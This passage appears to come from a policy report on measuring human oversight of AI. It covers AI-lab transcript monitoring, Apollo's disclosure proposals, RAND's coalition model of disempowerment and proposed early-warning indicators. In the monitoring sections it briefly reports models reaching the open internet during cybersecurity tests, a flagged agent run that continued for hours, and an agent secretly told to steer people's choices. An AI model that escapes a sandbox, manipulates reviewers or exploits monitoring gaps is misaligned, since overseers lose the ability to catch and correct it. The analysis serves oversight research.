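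Anthropic points out that the comparison favored the models, since it included only moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement. A model could score well by suggesting almost any sensible alternative, and a Claude judge may prefer answers that resemble its own. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, because the newer model was tested under the same favorable conditions as the older one. It suggests that models are getting better at choosing the next step in a project. Choosing which projects are worth starting is harder to test, and Anthropic still describes that as a human advantage.

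### Why the remaining human steps come under pressure

As with trading, competition encourages companies to automate, and the incentive to remove a human step grows as everything around it gets faster. Pistillo and colleagues base this argument on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. For a project with one part done by agents and another by people, it amounts to:

New total time = time for the agents' part ÷ their speed-up + time for the people's part

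Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 90 go to coding and experiments and ten to human review and approval. If agents do the coding and experiments ten times faster, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 hours, and human review takes up more than half of that time. If agents also took over the review and did it ten times faster, the total would fall to ten hours, a saving of 47%. Delegating only the review in the original 100-hour project would have saved 9%.

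Companies have less incentive to automate the review if something other than people also slows the project. If 40 of the 90 hours are experiments that must wait for computer chips, the project takes 5 + 40 + 10 = 55 hours with agents, and automating the review saves 16%. AI companies do run short of computing power, so this objection is realistic, but it only weakens the argument.

Anthropic has automated part of its code review by having Claude read proposed changes before the company adds them to its codebase. A retrospective test found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the result is a good reason to add an AI reviewer. It doesn't show that an AI reviewer could replace people, because nobody reported how many bugs it would miss that people catch.

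### One record in a million

AI monitors also search the records of what Anthropic's agents do, known as transcripts, for harmful or unwanted behaviour. They flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. Software then filters and summarises the flags, and people read about 50 transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues used these numbers to estimate the share that people read:

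1. If the monitors flag two transcripts per thousand, 100,000 flags imply 50 million transcripts a week. If they flag one per thousand, the total is 100 million.
2. People read 50 of them, which is between one in a million and one in two million.
3. Of the flagged transcripts alone, people read one in 2,000.

OpenAI's disclosures imply a higher rate. Its monitors sent between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of internal coding agents to people for review. Pistillo and colleagues summarise both companies' figures by saying that people review less than 0.01% of agents' activity.

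The estimate for Anthropic covers only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI monitors most, but not all, of the settings where it uses its models. Transcripts also vary in how much work they record, since one could contain a brief question and another a whole day's work. The biggest omission is ordinary supervision. Engineers usually look at the programs they ask agents to write, but the 50 transcripts include only those that people read for safety monitoring. Nobody has published a figure for how much supervision engineers do. They are unlikely to check everything, because Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all that their agents write.

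### Why reading so little may still be enough

People who read transcripts at random would almost never find a rare problem. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet. If each test had produced 100 transcripts, a person reading 50 random ones a week would have needed more than 450 years on average to find the first. An automated search is the only practical way to look for something so rare, though its results don't show what it missed.

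Whether review works depends on how well each step passes problems on to the next:

Share of problems caught = *m* × *f* × *h*

Here *m* is the share of problems the monitors flag, *f* is the share of flagged problems the filters pass to a person, and *h* is the share of these the person recognises. If these shares are 90%, 80% and 90%, the company catches about 65% of problems, even if people read only one transcript in a million. If staff instead read a random 1% of transcripts and recognised 90% of the problems in them, the company would catch 0.9% of problems.

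The low reading rate is therefore weak evidence that review fails, but the companies have not shown that it works. Apollo has tested how much some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors miss, which is relevant to *m*. There is very little evidence on the other two steps. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate its summaries or its human reviewers, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

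### What Apollo wants companies to disclose

Pistillo and colleagues want the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) to develop a reporting standard. Companies could report publicly or in confidence to the government, and outsiders would check the reports. The proposal includes seven disclosures.

| Part of research | What the company would disclose |
|---|---|
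| Review | The share of planted flaws that both AI monitors and people miss |
| Review | The time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix |
| Direction | The automation level for each type of task |
| Direction | The computing power and other resources that agents can use without a person's approval |
| Authorisation | A list of the decisions reserved for people |
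| Authorisation | The share of deliberately flawed proposals that people reject |
| Authorisation | Every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway |

An incident that OpenAI disclosed in September shows why the times of detection, review and shutdown need separate entries. A monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Faster monitoring would hardly have shortened the incident. Knight Capital had a similar problem in 2012, when it was slow to shut down its trading software.

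Pistillo and colleagues also worry about a sudden surge of flags. At 50 transcripts a week, they point out, people would need 100 weeks to read 5,000. But Anthropic's monitors already produce 100,000 flags in a normal week, and software sets nearly all of them aside, so a surge is dangerous mainly if the software cannot safely dismiss the flags. It is unknown how many such flags people could handle in an emergency.

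### Decisions reserved for people

A list of decisions reserved for humans is probably the easiest of the seven disclosures to make. Senior staff, such as chief executives and safety committees, make the most consequential decisions, but it is unclear which of these the companies would keep with humans no matter how capable their agents became. Anthropic told investors in November that it was considering "human review and approval of certain decisions", but did not say which ones.

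Pistillo and colleagues suggest several candidates:

- starting an expensive training run or scaling up an experiment
- using a particular version of a model as the basis for further development
- releasing a model, inside the company or to the public
- relaxing the oversight of AI agents
- delaying or pausing development because of a risk
- retiring or replacing a model

The decision to relax oversight is among the most consequential, because people need oversight to notice when any of the other decisions has gone wrong. Epoch AI's list of research tasks includes choosing experiments and committing large amounts of computing power, but it does not include relaxing oversight.

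The list would also need thresholds. If people must approve any experiment above a certain size, an agent or a hurried engineer could run ten smaller ones instead. A limit on the total computing power an agent can use in a week would be harder to get around.

Reserving a decision for people does not guarantee that they will judge it independently. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial by Anthropic researchers in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. Measuring the agent's influence would require knowing how often people would have chosen the same option without it. The suggested test using flawed proposals would avoid this problem, because a careful reviewer should reject them all.

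### Cost, confidentiality and gaming

Reading 1% of Anthropic's weekly transcripts, at ten minutes each, would take between 2,100 and 4,200 people working full time. Using AI to read them also costs money. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent about $400,000 on AI use to investigate one incident, which had left about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments. METR also had to worry about whether its AI assistants were describing the evidence correctly.

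Apollo's proposals mostly avoid this burden because they involve testing only a sample. If a company planted 400 flaws a year and every one reached a human reviewer, reviewers would read about eight more transcripts each week, on top of the usual 50. The company would also need skilled staff to design realistic flaws, and it would have to make sure that no planted flaw ended up in a real product.

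Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. The company also dropped a planned check of how much computing power it devotes to safety. The trading firms made much the same argument about helping competitors when they refused to show the CFTC their source code. That argument is reasonable for details of how a company trains its models, but much less so for the share of planted flaws that its reviewers miss, which would be of little use to a competitor. Confidential reports to the government would protect the details, but the public would have to trust officials to act on the reports.

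Companies could also manipulate the figures. A company selling shares to the public, as Anthropic was preparing to do in November, might want to look highly automated, while one that fears regulation might not. A company that rates its own work could move tasks between levels 3 and 4 without changing how anyone works. It could also plant flaws that are easy to find, or let its reviewers guess when they are being tested. Pistillo and colleagues accept that such tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch in normal conditions, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

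Outside testers could choose the flaws and the dates. Apollo already does similar work and stands to gain if governments require such testing, but that is a reason to let several organisations compete for the job rather than leave it to the companies. The testers would need access to internal systems, and each company currently decides how much access to give.

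## Indicators that could give early warning

Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's new code. This figure could mean that the company's engineers have lost influence over their work, or that they can now build far more of what they want. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online essay, raises this problem with many proposals for tracking gradual disempowerment, because they measure how much people use AI without separating the uses that strengthen people from those that weaken them. The problem matters because people have begun to build trackers, such as the website *Tracking AI Influence*, which gathers metrics on AI's role in the economy, culture and society.

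The essay contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator and picks from the results. Both may use software, but the artist has much more control over the picture. To tell such cases apart, the essay suggests adding interviews, checking whether people can predict what a system will do, and sending human overseers examples they should reject. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists the research priorities of Kulveit and colleagues, the first of which is distinguishing AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

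An indicator also has to change before the damage is done. *AI amplified democratic backsliding an exploration*, which describes work on an index of democratic risk, argues that existing indices capture only threats that have already materialised. Such indices are of little use if AI makes the damage harder to reverse, so the project looks for small early triggers.

### Who can settle the outcome

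*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, by Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, examines people's power to decide rather than their use of AI. Its model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle an outcome if its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if it would lose that power when any member left. The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

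In a committee of seven that decides by majority, any four members can carry a vote, so there are 35 minimal winning coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace the human members one at a time.

| Committee | Human share of votes | Minimal coalitions that are all human | Minimal coalitions that are all AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 humans | 100% | 35 | 0 |
| 6 humans, 1 AI system | 86% | 15 | 0 |
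| 5 humans, 2 AI systems | 71% | 5 | 0 |
| 4 humans, 3 AI systems | 57% | 1 | 0 |
| 3 humans, 4 AI systems | 43% | 0 | 1 |

With five humans and two AI systems, people still hold 71% of the votes, but only 5 of the 35 four-member winning coalitions are all human. Most of the decline comes at the start, since replacing the first person with an AI system removes 20 all-human coalitions. The composition of winning coalitions is therefore a more sensitive early measure than the share of votes. Their size doesn't change as AI systems replace people, so it gives no early warning.

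Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which AI can reduce human agency:

- **Human disenfranchisement**, in which fewer people take part. If two of the five humans leave and the two AI systems stay, three votes win, and 1 of the 10 minimal coalitions is all human.
- **AI enfranchisement**, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. If two more AI systems join the original five humans and two AI systems, five votes win, and only 1 of 126 minimal coalitions is all human.
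- **AI agenda control**, in which AI systems shape the options that people see. Five humans could hold every vote on which of three suppliers to hire, after software had discarded 40 others. Every coalition would be human, but none could choose a discarded supplier.

In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of these, because people do not know about the options they never see. A count of final votes would miss it. To include it, an analyst would have to treat drawing up the shortlist as a separate decision and ask who could settle it.

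In the model's end state, one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This would also be true under a human dictator, so counting coalitions is of little use without knowing their members.

Counting members also assumes that they decide independently. If the two AI systems on the seven-member committee run on the same base model and always agree, they decide the outcome whenever the five humans split three to two. That happens 62.5% of the time if each human is equally likely to vote either way. People who rely on the same adviser create a similar problem, because the count would still include five humans even if they all followed one chatbot's recommendation.

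Markets are harder still to fit into the model, since nobody votes on a price. The model suits boards, courts, parliaments and safety committees much better. For high-stakes fields such as these, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions, varying by field.

### What people hand over to chatbots

*Who's in Charge?* offers evidence on how individuals form the views that they bring to a decision. Its researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three kinds of risk:

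- The chatbot could give someone a false picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion.
- The person could hand over moral judgments, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- The person could hand over actions that ought to reflect their own values, such as what to write in a message ending a relationship.

To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe, and software grouped similar cases into summaries without verbatim quotations. In a test, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient standard, because a program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The larger model was presumably much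 better than that, but the rates are still approximate.

| Finding | Rate |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of a false picture of reality | 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe risk in each of the other two categories | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that someone had adopted a false belief and acted on it | 0.048% |
| Signs that someone had taken an action against their own values | 0.018% |
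| Moderate or severe risk of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe risk of any kind, software development | Under 1% |

The last two rows are a good reason for weighting. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, so the overall average mostly reflects requests for help with code. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote may never return to say so.

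Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risk more often than average. Ratings were also above average when a user had adopted a false belief, but well below average when a user had acted against their own values, often with regret. People are unlikely to complain about a false belief they still hold. A company that tracked only user satisfaction could therefore mistake the growth of this problem for success.

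The researchers also classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risk became more common, especially from about June 2025. They could not determine why, but one possible cause is a change in who leaves feedback. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations carry a serious risk and 400 others are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model cuts those complaints to 100, the risky share rises from 5% to about 7%, even though no more people are at risk.

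### Eight candidate indicators

The formal model and the chatbot study describe two parts of human control, but neither gives a measure that a regulator could apply to an insurer, a trading firm and an AI company alike. The next table lists eight candidates.

| Indicator | Calculation | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes-weighted share | Weight of automated decisions ÷ weight of all decisions | A log of decisions and an agreed weight for each |
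| Stage delegated | The same share, calculated separately for each stage of a decision | A record of who or what performed each stage |
| Override rate | Recommendations that people reject or change ÷ recommendations they review | Each recommendation and the final decision |
| Seeded-error detection | Planted errors that people catch ÷ planted errors | Realistic errors and an independent tester |
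| Time available to intervene | Time until serious harm − time people need to notice, decide and stop the system | Time-stamped logs and drills |
| Concentration | The concentration index, adjusted for shared errors | Owners, suppliers and behaviour under stress |
| Who sets the options | Audited decisions in which people prefer a discarded option ÷ audited decisions | Every option that existed before software filtered them |
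| Reversibility | Performance without the software now ÷ performance before its adoption | Regular samples of unassisted work |

### Shares and stages

The weighted share would have given almost no warning of the market failures. It was tiny for portfolio insurance in 1987 and showed no jump before the flash crash or the Treasury move of 2014. The share changes mainly when people adopt new systems, and the systems involved in these failures, like Knight Capital's router, were already in place.

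A record of each stage of a decision would have given better warning of the 1987 crash, because it would have shown that models were choosing when to sell. It would not have helped before the 2010 flash crash, because Waddell & Reed had also used algorithms for its earlier sale, but with stricter limits. The record therefore needs to include the limits on each program.

Both measures are easy to manipulate by changing definitions. Pinterest could more than double the fully automated share of moderation across five platforms by relabelling its own decisions, and a trading firm can name a manager who approves everything as the decision-maker. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) predicts that organisations which make AI easier to deploy, without protecting human authority, will develop approval chains that are "ratificatory rather than reconstructive". People in these chains would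 approve decisions they could not have worked out themselves. An auditor could test for this by asking a sample of approvers to justify a decision from the original evidence, without the machine's summary.

### Overrides and planted errors

How often people override an AI recommendation is among the trends that Boudreaux would watch. A falling override rate has two opposite explanations, however. The software may be making fewer mistakes, or people may have stopped looking for them. The rate depends on both:

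Override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of correct ones that they reject. In this example, *f* is always 1%.

| | Wrong recommendations | Share of these that reviewers catch | Override rate | Errors that get through, as a share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
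| At the start | 10% | 80% | 8.9% | 2.0% |
| Later, with better software | 2% | 80% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Later, with inattentive reviewers | 10% | 17% | 2.6% | 8.3% |

An organisation that saw its override rate fall from 8.9% to 2.6% could not tell from that alone whether errors had fallen by four-fifths or quadrupled. A high override rate is not necessarily good either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review by Sánchez (2026), includes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access apparently did not use much of what GPT-4 got right, so they would have scored higher if they had followed it more often.

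A manager can also easily inflate the override rate by telling staff to reject 5% of recommendations or make trivial edits. Time per decision helps expose rubber-stamping, as it did at Cigna, but it can't show whether slow reviewers are careful.

Planted errors measure *c* directly. Regulators in other fields already require similar tests, as Pistillo and colleagues point out. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds to see how often they notice them. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results only the tester knows, and they face sanctions if they don't.

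Medical experiments suggest that such tests would find real weaknesses. Sánchez reports that people read medical images much less accurately when AI gave them a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Even doctors trained in how AI works followed wrong advice from a model. These studies were small or artificial, so they do not establish how often this happens in hospitals.

This test would probably have revealed the problems at Citigroup and Cigna. A fake oversized order, sent through a copy of the London system, would have shown whether traders read the list of 711 warnings and whether the covering desk responded to alerts. Adding a few hundred deliberately wrong denials to Cigna's batches would have shown how many a doctor could catch when spending 1.2 seconds on each case. At Knight, a test alarm could have shown that staff did not read the router's e-mails. The method would not have helped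 in the crashes of 1987 and 2010, because no one reviewed the programs' orders before they reached the market.

Even if reviewers catch all 60 planted errors in a test, they could still be missing up to about 5% of errors of that kind. A company can also inflate its score by planting obvious errors or warning its staff. One reader of the essay on measuring disempowerment says that testers tend to plant the failures they already expect. Oversight can also fail after someone notices a problem, because the organisation responds slowly or fears legal liability for admitting it. A complete test should therefore continue until somebody has fixed the planted error.

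### Time to intervene

People can supervise a system in practice only if they can stop it before it does serious harm. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* proposes studying whether trading, insurance underwriting and fraud detection become irreversible in practice before any real human review takes place. The calculation is a subtraction:

Time margin = time until serious harm − (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop the system)

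Measuring whether people can intervene in time requires a definition of serious harm. Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute. If serious harm meant losing more than $50 million, Knight had about five minutes to act after the market opened. It took about 45, so its margin, the time available minus the time taken, was about −40 minutes. The first of 97 warning e-mails had arrived 89 minutes before the opening, but Knight did not act on it.

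In the Citigroup incident, European shares fell about 4% within five minutes of the first sales, but the trader did not cancel the order until 14 minutes after the first warnings appeared. In the sterling crash of 2016, people had about 40 seconds to respond. No training would let a person investigate and act in that time, so only automatic controls set in advance would have been useful.

The margin is one of the few measures that could have given warning well before these accidents. A surprise drill at Knight in July 2012 would have revealed that nobody knew when to disconnect a faulty router. Waddell & Reed's program could sell many times faster than the company's previous large sale, and anyone who compared the instructions for the two sales beforehand could have seen how much less time people would have. The measure would have been less useful to outsiders, who could not see those instructions.

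Companies can make their shutdown times look shorter by starting the clock when a reviewer opens an alert instead of when the system begins to misbehave. They can also schedule drills for a quiet morning when their best engineers are at work. An outside tester who chooses when the drill starts can prevent both. The drill should end only when the system has stopped, because shutdown can be slow even after a prompt review, as it was in OpenAI's incident.

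### Shared rules

The concentration index would have given no warning in 2010, and it was not much use in 1987 either, since many separate institutions followed the same selling rule. A more informative ratio compares what that rule would make its followers do with what the rest of the market could absorb:

Common-rule exposure = sales that the programs would attempt after a given price fall ÷ amount that regular intermediaries could buy

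In 1987, portfolio insurance models required selling at least a fifth of the insured stock, or $12 billion to $18 billion, after a 10% fall. The NYSE's specialists could buy no more than $3 billion, so the ratio of automated selling to buying capacity was at least between 4 and 6. It had more than quadrupled during the year because insured assets had. In the E-mini market in 2010, the ratio was about 12.5, based on one program to sell 75,000 contracts and intermediaries who never held more than about 6,000.

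This ratio would have been high before both crashes, but also on calm days, when other investors were ready to buy. VPIN also gave false alarms, but more of them are acceptable in a measure of vulnerability if the response is inexpensive, such as requiring a minimum price on very large orders.

Regulators would need to know the rules inside firms' programs, including the risk limits that force funds to sell. Firms could hide a shared rule by writing it in different ways or splitting it between a trading model and a risk system. Testing the programs on the same simulated price fall would avoid this problem, because it records what the programs do rather than how firms describe them.

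### Missing options

Agenda control is the hardest part of the RAND model to measure, because the evidence is the options that nobody saw. Counting the options that come from software would not help much. For example, a search engine finds nearly every hotel a traveller considers, and most travellers would be worse off without it.

An audit could check whether software is discarding better options than the one chosen. Software that narrows 43 suppliers to three, for example, would have to keep the full list. For a random sample of decisions, reviewers who had not seen the shortlist would compare the chosen supplier with several of the discarded ones. If they preferred a discarded supplier in 12 of 200 decisions, the rate would be 6%. The reviewers might be wrong, and the software might have used information they lacked, but a rising rate would still be a reason to examine how the software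 narrows the list.

Boudreaux lays out his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it offers. As a second test, an organisation could require the same in a random tenth of its decisions, then check whether the options and final choices differ from those in the rest. If the two groups became more alike each year, people might be learning from the software, or they might have stopped thinking of alternatives.

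No record from the market cases shows whether this indicator would have changed early enough to give warning. Cigna's list comes closest, because it determined which claims the doctors saw and which denial they were asked to sign. A company could defeat the audit by adding hopeless options to the discarded ones, so an outsider should check that the list contains everything the software originally found.

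### Can people take the work back?

Sienicki and Sienicki treat people's present influence and their chance of permanently losing it as separate quantities. People who have delegated almost every decision may still be able to recover control, while people who still make most decisions may depend on a few experts who are about to retire.

According to RAND, control could be hard to recover because AI systems in charge might not give it back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once could be too costly and complicated. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and maintain the expertise and institutional knowledge to do it.

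*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formal version of the comparison this requires:

Disempowerment = what the person could originally achieve alone − what the person can expect to achieve with the adviser

A positive number means advice has left the person worse off by their own original standards. The paper also tracks a fallback, which is what the person can still achieve while ignoring the adviser. As the adviser's influence grows, this fallback can shrink even if the person's goals stay the same. Each year, a doctor could get better results with AI but worse results when it is unavailable. The model leaves out advisers changing what people want, which is close to the risk to moral judgments examined in the chatbot study.

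Colonoscopy provides some of the best evidence on skill loss. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel with a camera. In a 2025 Polish study, which Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before they began using AI routinely. Afterwards, their detection rate without AI was 22.4%, a relative drop of about a fifth.

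The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have changed between the periods, such as which patients the doctors examined without AI. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal rather than proof of skill loss.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases and recorded how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

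| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well without AI at the end as at the beginning. The experienced doctors' performance did not change significantly in any phase.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The margin of error on the Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The Norwegian trial also counted different growths from the Polish study, and three of its inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Skill loss is plausible but unproven, and its size is unknown.

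Skill loss also does not always matter. In another randomised trial in Sánchez's review, AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%, so patients could benefit even if their doctors lost some unaided skill, as long as the AI worked. *Who's in Charge?* similarly argues that people who gain GPS and can no longer steer by the stars are no less able to live by their own values. Reversibility is most important where people may have to take over at short notice or need the skill to judge whether the machine is right.

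An organisation with skilled staff could still be unable to take decisions back from an automated system if it has too few people. Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials in two months. At ten minutes each, the same denials would take 50,000 hours, or the full-time work of roughly 150 doctors over those two months.

A manual fallback test would turn the software off for a random part of the work and record how many cases people complete, how many they get wrong and how long they take to resume normal service. Markets have had a few unplanned tests of this kind. CME Group's staff halted share index futures by hand four times in March 2020, taking about a minute each time. In October 2014, some firms switched off their automated Treasury quotes and traded manually or by voice, but the amount on offer was far below normal. That does not show how well the firms could trade by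 hand, since many may have wanted to trade less.

A yearly count of people able to make markets by hand would have fallen long before the 2010 crash, as high-frequency firms replaced the specialists. But the decline may not have been a useful warning, because the count would not have shown whether the specialists could have handled the crash. They could not absorb the selling in 1987, and human traders withdrew alongside trading programs when sterling crashed.

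Organisations can pass a fallback test by choosing their best staff, their easiest cases or a date that everyone knows. Selecting staff, cases and dates at random prevents much of this. It would be unethical to run a test by withdrawing a medical tool that clearly helps patients, so hospitals might instead use recorded examinations with known results.

### A proposal for six indicators

The six indicators below are a proposal, and their thresholds are judgments that would need testing in each field. The share of decisions at each stage is meant to show where to look, and the other five whether people still have control there.

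| Indicator | When to act (proposed) | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Share by stage | The automated share of choices or approvals rises by 10 percentage points in a year, or the number that people make falls by a quarter | Run the other tests on that work |
| Planted errors | Reviewers catch fewer than 80%, or 10 percentage points fewer than a year earlier | Delegate no more of that work until they improve |
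| Time margin | Stopping the system in a surprise drill takes more than half of the time available | Slow the system down or add an automatic limit |
| Common-rule exposure | The ratio exceeds 1 | Require price limits, or limits on how fast the programs can sell |
| Missing options | People prefer a discarded option in more than 5% of audited decisions | Have people list their own options before they see the software's |
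| Performance without the software | It falls below 90% of its level before adoption, or staff could not handle the most urgent cases | Schedule regular unassisted work and keep enough trained people |

The override rate is not among the indicators because a rise or fall in it could be either good or bad. It is still useful alongside planted errors. If reviewers override the software less often but catch the same share of planted errors, that suggests the software has improved. The ordinary concentration index is also left out because it would have given no warning in the crashes, although competition authorities have other reasons to calculate it.

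Some thresholds are useful only with enough data. With 100 planted errors a year, a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80% is just large enough to distinguish from chance. Skill loss is much harder to detect. If doctors normally find adenomas in 28.4% of patients, a hospital would need nearly 4,000 unassisted colonoscopies before adopting the software and as many afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-tenth drop in that rate. It would need about 800 in each period to detect a loss as large as the Polish one. Hospitals would have to pool their results and start collecting them before adoption, because they cannot measure the original rate afterwards.
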